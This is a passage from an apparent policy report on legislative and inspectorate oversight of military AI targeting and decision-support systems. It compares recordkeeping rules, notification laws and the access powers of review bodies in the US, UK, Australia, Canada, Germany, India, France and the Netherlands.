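- The Pentagon must update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year. The White House text asks that AI systems respect the chain of command, but it does not say whether the directive should cover software that recommends targets.
- Two other bodies, the Committee on National Security Systems and the president's budget office, must issue a policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy should follow the rules for other government AI "to the extent appropriate".
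- Contracts or other measures must prevent a supplier from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use, but the memorandum gives outsiders no right that they could enforce in court.

The rule on suppliers may be the most useful of these for an investigator. Its stated purpose is to protect forces that depend on the software, but a government that has to approve each material change should also know which version was running on a given day. Knowing this would reduce the "version drift" problem that Wei and Shu describe, provided that someone kept the approvals.

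Reports under the memorandum mostly stay within the executive branch. For example, an agency that keeps working with a supplier whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the policy must report the exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require it to notify Congress. The reporting requirements in the new governance policy could be broader, though the memorandum does not specify who should receive those reports.

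The governance policy, the update to the directive and a classified annex were all due by September 3. It is unclear whether the administration has issued them. The annex could contain rules on recording AI recommendations, in which case only people with clearance would know what an agency had to keep. A cleared overseer should ask for the rules before the records, because without the rules it is hard to tell whether a gap in the file is lawful.

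EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. This is harsh, since the memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance and orders new testing methods, but the criticism is partly justified when it comes to records. The memorandum defines "controllability" partly as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, but it lets agencies decide whether to store what they monitor.

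O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's order by blocking the removal of humans from the use of force. The conflict may be smaller than they suggest, because the memorandum does not order anyone to remove humans. A statute would instead set a minimum that later versions of the directive could not go below.

### Proposals to widen Directive 3000.09

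House section 1524 and NSPM-11 would both change the same directive, but only the House text settles what the directive covers. Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change".

A more modest option is to keep the directive's structure and revise its terms. Just Security has argued that the directive's definitions of autonomous weapons need an update more than an overhaul. That may be right for drones that can search for targets on their own, but updating the definitions would not extend the directive to the planning software that the House text covers.

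The Pentagon may see less need for a wider directive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, its position is that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is legally sound, but it also makes records more important, because an officer who bears that responsibility may need to prove what the software showed and what it left out.

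If the directive were widened so that the same senior reviews applied to every tool that "materially influences" a decision, the Pentagon might have to examine mapping programs and translation software as closely as a system that picks targets. To avoid this, House section 1524 calls for categories of AI systems, with constraints suited to each. The basic duty to keep records could reasonably apply to all these systems, because automatic logging takes much less effort than a senior review.

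### What an investigator would still lack

Just Security's main criticism of the Senate bills is that they give little guidance on what an agency must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. Kelly's bill, for instance, would preserve "records relating to targeting decisions", but an agency could comply with a file that held only the target's coordinates, the officer's name and the time of approval. That file would omit most of what the warehouse record contained, including the warnings and the ranked alternatives.

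The bills also concentrate on technical failures. Few require reports of civilian harm, or of cases in which people relied too heavily on the software. None systematically requires an AI-specific assessment of civilian harm before a system enters service, and none sets rules for reviewing a strike when AI may have contributed to civilian deaths. Kelly's bill would make a civilian-harm office in the Pentagon permanent, but it does not connect the office to the bill's AI provisions. As a result, the people who investigate deaths could end up working from different files than those in the incident repository.

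The bills also largely omit the early stages of targeting. Just Security points out that they mostly regulate autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force, although AI may introduce an error earlier, when it helps to nominate a target or study a person's daily movements. Records that begin at the approval would not show the source of such an error.

The bills also focus on the law of armed conflict. Just Security says that US forces have killed more than 200 people in the Caribbean and Pacific on suspicion of drug trafficking, outside any armed conflict, where human rights law sets stricter limits on killing. If AI helped to select such targets, an investigator would need to know both why the software selected a particular boat and why officers considered lethal force necessary. A record designed only for military targets might not cover the officers' reasons.

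William Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he doubts that officials will loosen restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve. A rule written for software that confuses tanks with trucks could delay a later version that rarely does, and officers might keep using a worse method because it was already approved.

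This is a strong argument against fixed limits on what software may do, but a weaker one against requiring records. A duty to store inputs, outputs and decisions does not stop anyone from using a better tool, and the stored results can help prove that it is better. But if a statute lists in detail the fields that records must contain, the list could become outdated. For example, a field for "ranked alternatives" makes sense for software that displays five buildings, but much less sense for an AI agent that revises an entire plan every few minutes.

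The statute could address both concerns by stating what a record must show, such as what evidence supported the target and what the approving officer saw. The department could then choose the fields and revise them every year. This leaves some power with the agency under review, so Congress would also need to see the list of fields and each change to it. The existing duty to notify the defense committees of changes to Directive 3000.09 offers a model.

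### The European Union's logging rules and their military exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about logs than the American bills appear to be. It classes some systems as high-risk, including many used in policing, hiring and border control. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Suppliers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. National authorities can obtain a supplier's logs if they give reasons for the request.

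For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the act requires logs to show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. A match resembles a mission recommendation in form, because the software flags a person in an image as possibly wanted by the police and a human decides whether to act. These requirements show that legislators can specify some log fields without knowing how the model works.

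These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, so there is no experience of how well the logs serve investigators.

The act will not help with military recommendations, because it exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. Member states had a legal reason for insisting on it, since the EU treaties leave national security to them. Each state can still write its own logging rules for its armed forces.

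The word "exclusively" matters for software with both civilian and military customers. If a company sold an image-analysis program to a police force for a high-risk use, the act would cover that use, and the company would have to build in the logging. The company could sell the same program to an army with the logging switched off. A defense ministry could close much of this gap through contracts that ask suppliers to leave the civilian logging on and add the fields that targeting requires.

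A military rule should require records to be kept for years instead of copying the six-month minimum. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab strike more than three weeks after the six-month mark, August 28, 2026. The rule would also need to ban deleting anything connected to a strike once someone had alleged civilian harm or opened an inquiry.

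## What legislatures may see

A duty to keep recommendation records does not determine who may read them. Many parliaments have a small committee with a statutory right to classified material that other members never see. But the same statute often contains an operations exclusion, which bars an overseer from examining particular, ongoing or planned operations. Recommendation records almost always concern a particular operation, so a committee with broad access to classified material may still have no right to see them.

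The Australia Institute (2020) compared parliamentary committees that oversee intelligence agencies. All the committees could examine the agencies' administration and budgets, and most could examine policy or legislation. They differed most in whether they could examine operations.

The exclusions have a purpose. A legislator who learned of a raid the day before might leak it, or press ministers to call it off for political reasons. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, describe a bargain in which governments gave committees classified material on the understanding that they would not second-guess operations under way. The terms of the bargain vary by country:

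| Committee | Main obstacle to seeing an operation's records | Reach over the military |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | Executive veto | Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force |
| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Flat exclusion of past, current and planned operations | Defense intelligence agencies |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation for Intelligence | Flat exclusion of ongoing operations and the instructions for them | Intelligence services |
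| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | Executive veto, with reasons | National security activities in general |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | No jurisdiction over most of the military | Military counterintelligence |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No statutory right to classified briefings | The defense ministry |

### Britain's three routes to an operation

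The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses, none of them ministers. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* lets the committee examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with other intelligence and security activities listed in a memorandum it agrees with the prime minister.

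The committee may consider a particular operational matter in any of three situations:

- The committee and the prime minister both accept that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest.
- The prime minister asks the committee to consider it.
- An agency or department volunteers the information, whether or not the committee asked for it.

In the first two situations, an agency must produce what the committee requests unless a senior minister decides to withhold it. Under the voluntary route, nobody has to produce anything. A minister may withhold "sensitive" information if national security requires it. The act defines such information to include details of past, current and planned operations, and material from a foreign government that has not consented to its disclosure. If American software nominated a target for a British aircraft, the committee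 might need the US government's consent to see the recommendation.

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2025) said that it may have no right to require information on current operations, but that it had looked at them "on numerous occasions" with ministers' agreement. It was replying to Sir Ben Wallace, a former defence secretary, who had suggested on the radio in July 2025 that current operations were off limits to the committee. It added that its oversight of Defence Intelligence is statutory, not voluntary as Wallace had implied.

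A targeting tool in an ordinary air force headquarters is a harder case. The UK Government said in its notes on the act that it intended the committee to oversee substantively all of central government's intelligence and security activities. Ministers could still argue that a commander who picks a target from the tool's list is fighting a war rather than conducting an intelligence activity.

The committee's access also depends on the meaning of "operation", which the act does not define. If the night strike on the warehouse was an operation, the committee could ask for the file the next morning. If the operation was the whole campaign, it would have to wait until the war ended, and the software could repeat its mistake in the meantime. The prime minister has to agree that an operation is over, so the government's reading would probably prevail.

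The committee has a stronger position when it asks about the software in general, because the duty to produce information also applies to requests that do not relate to any particular operational matter. The committee could ask how often officers reject recommendations, how the agency measured the error rate, and when the cutoff score last changed. A minister could still refuse, and the committee would have to go back to the three routes to check any answers against a sample of individual records.

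The committee must also remove anything from its reports that the prime minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work, and it must disclose that it has removed something. The prime minister's review can take longer than the committee requests. The committee sent its report on China to the prime minister on May 15, 2023, asked for an answer within ten working days, and received one on June 21.

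### Australia's indirect route

Australia has a stricter exclusion, which bars its committee from reviewing particular operations even after they end. In 2018 Senator Rex Patrick introduced a bill to extend the committee's scrutiny to operations, according to the Parliament of Australia, but the exclusion is still in force.

Since June 4, 2026, Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* has allowed the parliamentary intelligence committee to ask the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security to inquire into whether an agency's operational activities were legal and proper. The inspector-general is an independent official with much greater access than the committee, and the request may concern a matter the committee could not review itself. It may not concern an individual complaint, and the inspector-general can decline it.

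The committee may learn little from the inquiry. The inspector-general must normally try to give it a written response, unless this would harm security, defense or foreign relations. The head of the agency under inquiry must also agree that the wording would not prejudice, among other things, operationally sensitive information. If the inspector-general and the agency head cannot agree, the committee is told only that their disagreement is why it received no response.

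The committee can now prompt an inquiry by someone able to read the files. It could do so, for example, if it suspected that software at the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation, which analyzes satellite imagery, kept nominating buildings based on old pictures. This is an improvement, but the agency's head could block the answer, and the committee cannot use this route for software that the armed forces run outside the intelligence agencies.

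Two other rules would make it hard for the committee to find a pattern of bad recommendations. The exclusion covers the agencies' operational methods, which could include the targeting software. The committee must also return or destroy classified documents as soon as possible after members examine them, so it could not easily compare this year's recommendations with last year's.

### France, Canada, Germany and India

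According to Malik and colleagues, French law denies the parliamentary delegation information about ongoing operations and the instructions that public authorities gave for them. An officer's approval of a strike might well count as such an instruction. The wording seems to allow the delegation more access once an operation is over.

Malik and colleagues consider Canada's law the best starting point for reform. The Canadian committee may review any national security activity unless the operation is ongoing and the minister determines that a review would be injurious. The minister must give reasons and cannot block the review once the operation ends. Access to a targeting file is more limited, because a separate provision lets ministers withhold certain operational secrets, including the government's plans for military operations, if they believe that providing them would harm national security.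 That power does not expire when the operation ends.

Germany's intelligence oversight panel covers the foreign, domestic and military counterintelligence services, so an army targeting system would normally fall outside its remit. Even within that remit, the government can withhold information at the core of its executive responsibility. The Bundestag's defense committee is better placed to examine such a system. The constitution gives it the powers of a committee of inquiry, and it used them after a German officer ordered a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed many civilians. Malik and colleagues scored only the intelligence panel, so their result understates what the German parliament as a whole can do after a strike.

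India's defense committee has 31 members and oversees the whole ministry, but it depends on what the ministry volunteers. It has no right to secret material, so its access is limited even without a specific exclusion.

### What the US Congress learns

Congress receives notices under several laws, and which law applies depends mainly on who carries out an operation and whether the government intends to acknowledge it.

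Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, covers activities meant to influence conditions abroad while concealing the US government's role. The president must approve each covert action in a written document called a finding, and normally must report the finding to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to the "Gang of Eight" (both parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee). Other committee members then get a general description. Within 180 days, the president must either give them access or send the eight a new statement of reasons, and the law does not limit the number of renewals.

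Findings must now be reported in writing. Some earlier restricted notifications were oral and often cursory, according to observers cited by the Congressional Research Service (2019).

A finding would not normally contain an AI recommendation. It typically authorizes a program that may involve many strikes, and it must name the participating agencies but need not name their software. But the law also lets either intelligence committee request any material that an agency holds on a covert action, and the agency must provide it, with "due regard" for protecting especially sensitive information. A committee could demand the ranked list behind a covert drone strike, including the candidates that officers rejected. The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, however, so this provision would not normally cover the air campaign in Iran.

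Section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation". The term covers lethal or capture operations against specific individuals, operations in defense of US forces or foreign partners, and rescues of people held by hostile foreign forces. The current text has no geographic limit, though older accounts of the law describe some. The original version applied only outside the United States and theaters of major hostilities, and a later one exempted Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq until Congress repealed that exemption in 2021.

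Whether Congress must be notified of a strike now depends more on the type of target than on the location. If US forces used Lavender-style scores to strike named people, they would have to notify Congress. They would not have to report the warehouse strike, because it was aimed at a building, unless the Pentagon classed it as self-defense.

The statute does not specify what the notice must contain. The Secretary sets the procedures and must tell the committees about changes 14 days in advance. The Pentagon could therefore add a line on whether software had nominated the target, without a new law. If that line had existed in early 2024, and the strike that killed a student in Iraq had counted as self-defense, someone would have had to establish within two days whether AI had contributed to the strike.

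Cyber operations have their own rules. Under section 484 of the U.S. Code, senior defense officials brief the defense committees every quarter on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations, command by command. They leave behind an unclassified memorandum and a classified "placemat" that summarizes the main points. Section 395 also requires written notice within 48 hours for riskier cyber operations, such as those with a medium or high estimate of collateral effects. This requirement applies only when the target is a foreign terrorist organization or a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities.

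A newer provision, the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*, requires notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives a requirement of Directive 3000.09. These notices will seldom involve mission recommendations, because the directive mostly excludes software that only advises.

| Law | When Congress hears | Would an AI recommendation be included? |
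|---|---|---|
| Covert-action findings (50 U.S.C. 3093) | Normally before the action starts | Not in the finding, but the intelligence committees can demand the records |
| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | Within 48 hours afterward | Only if the Pentagon chose to include it |
| Sensitive cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | Within 48 hours afterward | Only if the Pentagon chose to include it |
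| Cyber briefings (10 U.S.C. 484) | Every quarter | Very unlikely, since each briefing covers three months of operations |
| Weapon-directive waivers (10 U.S.C. 130g) | Within 30 days | No, only the reasons for the waiver, the system and the expected duration |

None of these laws requires the agency to send a recommendation record on its own initiative, and the bills of 2026 would mostly leave that unchanged. The military notices also cover only operations that took place, so they omit every proposal an officer turned down. Committees can subpoena documents, but usually only with the majority's support. The Democrats who asked about the Minab strike were in the minority, so they had to write letters.

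### The proposal for notice within 72 hours

In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed that governments notify a designated legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing certain autonomous cyber operations. The duty would apply to offensive operations that might harm civilian infrastructure and that use systems able to start an operation without a person approving each engagement in real time.

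The notice would confirm that the government had established internally who authorized and who commanded the deployment, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects. The government would keep the underlying evidence, and the committee would eventually publish a redacted summary.

A ministry could meet these requirements with a form letter. To prevent this, the committee could hold a closed session to question the technical staff who did the internal review. It might ask whether a reviewer had read the authorization, what they weighed in judging proportionality, and who signed off. Malik and colleagues argue that a false letter is easy to write, but several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent through repeated questioning. If a government failed to notify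 the committee, a separate legal duty to report would take effect.

The argument is plausible, but Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of it in classified oversight. They say the design borrows from British practice but goes further. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament hears ministers, agency heads and senior officials in private, and the 2013 act lets it take evidence on oath. But the act puts the duty to provide information on agency heads and ministers. A committee that wanted to question a junior analyst against a minister's wishes would need a stronger power.

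To see who could receive such a notice, Malik and colleagues scored six committees (those in the first table, with the US intelligence committees in place of Canada's) on five features: statutory access to secrets, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six appeared to have statutory access to secrets and closed sessions. But a notice sent within 72 hours of authorization would concern an operation that was about to start or already under way, and the exclusions cover such operations. The researchers concluded that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice, and only for covert actions.

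This goes too far in Britain's case. The paper covers only the route that requires an operation to be over, and omits the prime minister's power to refer a matter and the agencies' power to volunteer information. A British government could lawfully send the notice, although nothing obliges it to. The paper also omits section 395 when it describes US military cyber operations as reaching Congress only in quarterly summaries. That section already requires individual notice of some operations within 48 hours after they take place, rather than after they are authorized. The broader finding still holds, because none of the six committees has a general right to be told when a government authorizes such a system.

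Malik and colleagues checked their scoring by having three separate instances of a large language model score the same committees on the five features and on whether each could lawfully receive material about an ongoing or planned operation. All three instances agreed on 30 of the 36 scores. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence. The scores for that power are weak partly because the law does not fit a simple yes or no. The paper gives Britain a "yes", for example, although a minister can refuse a request.

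The instances matched the paper's own scores exactly in 53 percent of cases and came within one step in 94 percent. In all three sets of scores, only the US committees could clearly receive the notice, with Germany a partial case. This agreement is weak support, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. All three also gave Britain a "no" on ongoing operations, which is hard to reconcile with the voluntary route. Malik and colleagues say the check does not replace a second human coder.

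They also respond to the objection, which governments may raise, that the notice would expose military secrets. They say it contains confirmations and a description of scope, not evidence. This is only partly reassuring, because the scope of the targets may be the most sensitive fact about an operation that has not yet begun. They respond to the worry that the duty would discourage defensive uses of AI by saying that it exempts purely defensive tools, but a ministry might then be tempted to label a dual-purpose tool defensive.

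They take most seriously the objection that a government could avoid the duty by never completing the internal finding that triggers it. They accept that the notice itself cannot solve this, and recommend a law that attaches the duty to the authorization. The minister could postpone the committee's full review during the operation, but would have to give reasons and let the review proceed once the operation ended, as in Canada.

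### Adapting the notice to mission recommendations

As written, the proposal would not cover mission recommendations. It applies only when a system acts without real-time human approval, but a decision-support system sends its output to an officer for approval. Lavender would therefore be exempt no matter how briefly the officer checked its output.

Extending the duty to notify to every approved recommendation would overwhelm the committee in a campaign as fast as the one in Iran. A better rule would require notice of the decision to use a decision-support system in a particular campaign, and of each important change afterward, such as a different model or a lower cutoff score. The covert-action law offers a precedent, because it requires the president to report significant changes to an action Congress already knows about.

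The content of the notice would have to change too. With an autonomous cyber weapon, officials can describe the intended targets when they authorize its use. A system that nominates targets will produce most of its list after it is authorized, with a separate estimate of civilian harm for each entry. The first notice could therefore give only the categories of target, the cutoff, the limits on expected harm and the error rate in testing. A committee would then know which system to ask about, but not whether officers caught its mistakes.

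Closed questioning would carry over more easily. In the warehouse case, a committee could ask the officer whether the warning about the old image appeared on the screen, then compare the answer with the log. Closed questioning could also help settle the conflicting accounts of the alerts before the Minab strike.

A right to postpone review until an operation ends would need a time limit, because an army may use the same targeting software for years. The 180-day rule for the Gang of Eight could serve as a model if the law also capped the number of renewals.

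### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators may not use the access they have. In a 1984 article that Malik and colleagues cite, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", legislators routinely inspect an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarms", they respond when citizens, interest groups or others complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators rationally prefer fire alarms because patrols take more time and effort.

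Oversight that relies on complaints and press reports works poorly for mission recommendations. The people harmed by a bad recommendation usually live abroad and cannot vote, and they seldom know that software was involved. A rejected recommendation harms nobody, so nobody complains about it, even if it shows a fault that will matter next time. The Minab strike drew attention because it killed scores of children and because journalists could examine satellite images of the school. A strike that killed four people at a warehouse might not prompt any legislator to write a letter.

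Routine reviews offer legislators little reward. Reading target files takes time and technical knowledge, and members cannot tell voters what they found. In 2023, the British committee declined to monitor the secret recommendations of the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, explaining that limits on public reporting would prevent it from being transparent about its work, which would frustrate those with a stake in it. Members may also fear sharing the blame for a bad strike if they knew about the system beforehand and did not object.

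Malik and colleagues concede that questioning reviewers in closed session is a form of patrol, and that the theory predicts legislators will do too little of it. They hope a dated notice will help by turning an open-ended duty to look for problems into a limited duty to respond, but they leave open whether legislators would take it up. A notice is also a poor alarm if it arrives whether or not something has gone wrong. A committee might study one notice a year closely, but would probably start filing them unread if it received fifty.

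Legislators could leave most of the routine inspection to specialists and concentrate on what the specialists find. The Australian act of 2025 partly does this, because the committee chooses the subject and the inspector-general's staff read the files. This arrangement would work better if the agency's head could not withhold the results from the committee.

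## Inspectors and independent review bodies

Legislators fit oversight in among their other duties, but inspectors, auditors and expert reviewers read files for a living. Five questions help to compare them:

- Who appoints the overseers, and who can dismiss them?
- Can they compel the agency to produce records?
- Can they open the agency's systems themselves?
- Do they have technical staff who can make sense of what they find?
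- Does anyone have to act on their findings?

Few bodies do well on all five criteria. In the United States, the officials closest to targeting software work for the defense secretary, while auditors the secretary cannot dismiss have sometimes waited more than a year for sensitive military records.

### Lawyers and testers inside the Pentagon

A military legal adviser is often the first overseer to see a recommendation. In a targeting cell, a judge advocate can read the civilian-harm estimate alongside the commander, without requesting a file, and can question the use of an old satellite image while there is still time to get a new one. But the commander can overrule the advice, and few lawyers have the training to judge whether a displayed confidence of 87 percent is realistic.

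Legal advisers also have limited protection. Federal law bars Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers, but does not guarantee those lawyers their jobs. Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said military lawyers should not be roadblocks. More junior advisers can still object to a strike, but may now see more risk in doing so.

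Testing officials examine the software rather than individual strikes, and they can do so before a war. The president appoints the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation with the Senate's consent, and the law entitles the director to any Pentagon records the work requires. An office like this could discover that a system recognizes far fewer tanks in snow, and tell Congress. A major weapons program normally cannot enter full production until the director has reported, but the Pentagon can go ahead even if the report is bad.

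In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He described some of its functions as redundant or not required by law and expected the cut to save $300 million a year. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, from Defense News, adds that outside contractors had to end their support within seven days, though staffing later partly recovered.

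*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. A work stoppage on one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The director's legal right to the data did not change, but the staff temporarily lost a practical way of getting it.

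The office also took 90 of the 173 weapons programs off its oversight list. The Pentagon had canceled or merged some of them, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, each of the 30 positions would cover about 2.8 programs, twice as many as before the staff cut. Staff worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid certain tests. The Senate committee's defense bill would ask this office to test AI used in targeting.

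### The responsible-AI office

A division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the Pentagon's efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the Pentagon calls "Responsible AI". The division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) lists 378 reported uses of AI in the department that month, or 126 for each staff member. Even a full team of ten could not have examined them all closely.

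The office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the GAO report. A council that coordinates responsible-AI work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems they could have worked on together. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should write a charter and address the staffing.

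The Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where most targeting takes place. For target recommendations, the lack of these tools may matter more than the vacancies.

In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its AI office down the hierarchy, so the office's chief now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion" and quotes Jack Shanahan, who led the office's predecessor, as saying the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets the office move much more quickly.

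Shanahan and Mapes disagree about how fast the Pentagon will adopt AI, but for oversight it matters more that the office now answers to the official in charge of developing new technology. The responsible-AI division has a similar conflict within its own duties. Officials told GAO that it was supposed to speed up adoption and streamline policy barriers as well as assess and monitor systems. It mostly provides guidance, which the services apply themselves. Such a division can help a unit find faults in new software but is a poor choice for investigating a strike.

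### When a defense secretary can block an inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general has much stronger powers. The law gives the office a general right to the department's records, its own chief lawyer, and the power to subpoena documents and testimony from contractors. The subpoena power would help when the evidence is in a supplier's logs. The inspector general cannot subpoena federal employees to testify and has to use other procedures to get their testimony.

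The head of a US agency normally may not stop an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena, according to the text of the Inspector General Act published by HUD OIG, the housing department's inspector general. Congress made an exception for the Pentagon in 1982 and a similar one for the Treasury in 1988, as *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities*, a GAO report from 2009, explains. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Pentagon's exception applies when an inquiry needs information about:

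- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- ongoing criminal investigations by other parts of the Pentagon that relate to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

On these subjects, the inspector general is under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control". The secretary may forbid an inquiry at any stage, deny access to the information or stop a subpoena if he or she determines that this is necessary to preserve US national security interests. This power was still in the code in late September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General* (2026).

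Almost every recommendation record would fall under the exception. In the warehouse example, the file may no longer contain a sensitive plan because the strike is over, but the satellite images are clearly intelligence. The secretary could therefore block an inquiry into why four workers died, though probably not an audit of whether the contractor overcharged for the software.

The secretary's power to block an inquiry has a legitimate use, since investigators who question staff about a planned raid might expose it. The power is also hard to use in secret, because the inspector general must tell several congressional committees within 30 days that the secretary has used it, and the secretary must send them reasons within another 30. However, this section of the law does not let Congress reverse the decision, and Congress would not be notified if an inspector general avoided a subject because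 a refusal seemed likely.

An administration can also replace the inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### Five external bodies and their reach over the armed forces

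Four of the best-known external overseers specialize in intelligence or surveillance: Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and the Dutch review committee CTIVD. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits the whole federal government.

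| Body | Appointment and dismissal | Legal power of access | Reach over the armed forces | Review of AI use, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSIRA (Canada) | Government appoints after consulting party leaders; can dismiss only for cause | All information except cabinet confidences | National security and intelligence activities | Opened in October 2025 |
| Inspector-General (Australia) | Governor-general appoints after the prime minister consults the opposition leader; can dismiss for misbehavior or incapacity | Documents, sworn answers and entry to premises | Defense intelligence agencies | No published review known |
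| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Prime minister appoints a senior judge; dismissal normally needs a vote in both Houses | Documents, information and access to systems | Use of surveillance powers | No published review known |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Government appoints from lists drawn up by the lower house; can dismiss on grounds set by law | Direct access to all relevant information and systems | Military intelligence service | Announced in September 2025 |
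| GAO (United States) | President appoints with the Senate's consent for 15 years; only Congress can remove | Records within a reasonable time, with some exceptions for intelligence | Whole department | Published in October 2026 |

Governments help choose all of these overseers, but a defense minister cannot simply dismiss one over an unwelcome report. This protection is their main advantage over the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers.

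Their limited jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle to reviewing recommendation records. A recommendation often begins with an intelligence agency's data and ends in a military headquarters, and most of these bodies can review only part of that process. If an intercepted phone call had led the analyst to the warehouse, the British commissioner could check whether the interception was lawful, but not how the software ranked the building or why the officer approved the strike. The Australian inspector-general could examine how the country's imagery agency handled the August picture, but not what the air force did with it. CTIVD's authority would also end with the military intelligence service.

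NSIRA has a broader mandate, which covers any department's activities related to national security or intelligence. An airstrike in an ordinary war might or might not count. Canada created the agency partly because its predecessors could each review only one department, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2023 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. The council's members are oversight bodies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

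GAO can, in principle, follow a recommendation through the whole Pentagon. Its auditors usually assess how well programs and policies work rather than whether a particular strike was lawful, so they would be more likely to study the ranking software than the deaths at the warehouse.

### Opening the systems

CTIVD has the strongest formal access. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the committee can directly enter the systems of the Dutch services, whose employees must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. In a typical investigation, its staff first search the systems for policies, messages and other documents, then ask employees to explain what they found.

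The committee also uses this access for routine checks. The Dutch services sometimes discover software flaws that the manufacturer does not know about, and they have to decide whether to report each flaw or keep it secret for their own use. At least twice a year, CTIVD's staff draw a sample from the services' systems to check how they made those decisions. The same method would suit mission recommendations, including rejected ones.

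Other countries have versions of direct access. New Zealand's inspector-general has terminals in its own offices that connect to the agencies' systems. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes this arrangement as an ideal model. British law requires agencies to give the commissioner access to their systems on request. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), the letter that opened its AI review, told ministers that NSIRA might ask for system access and independently inspect some technical systems.

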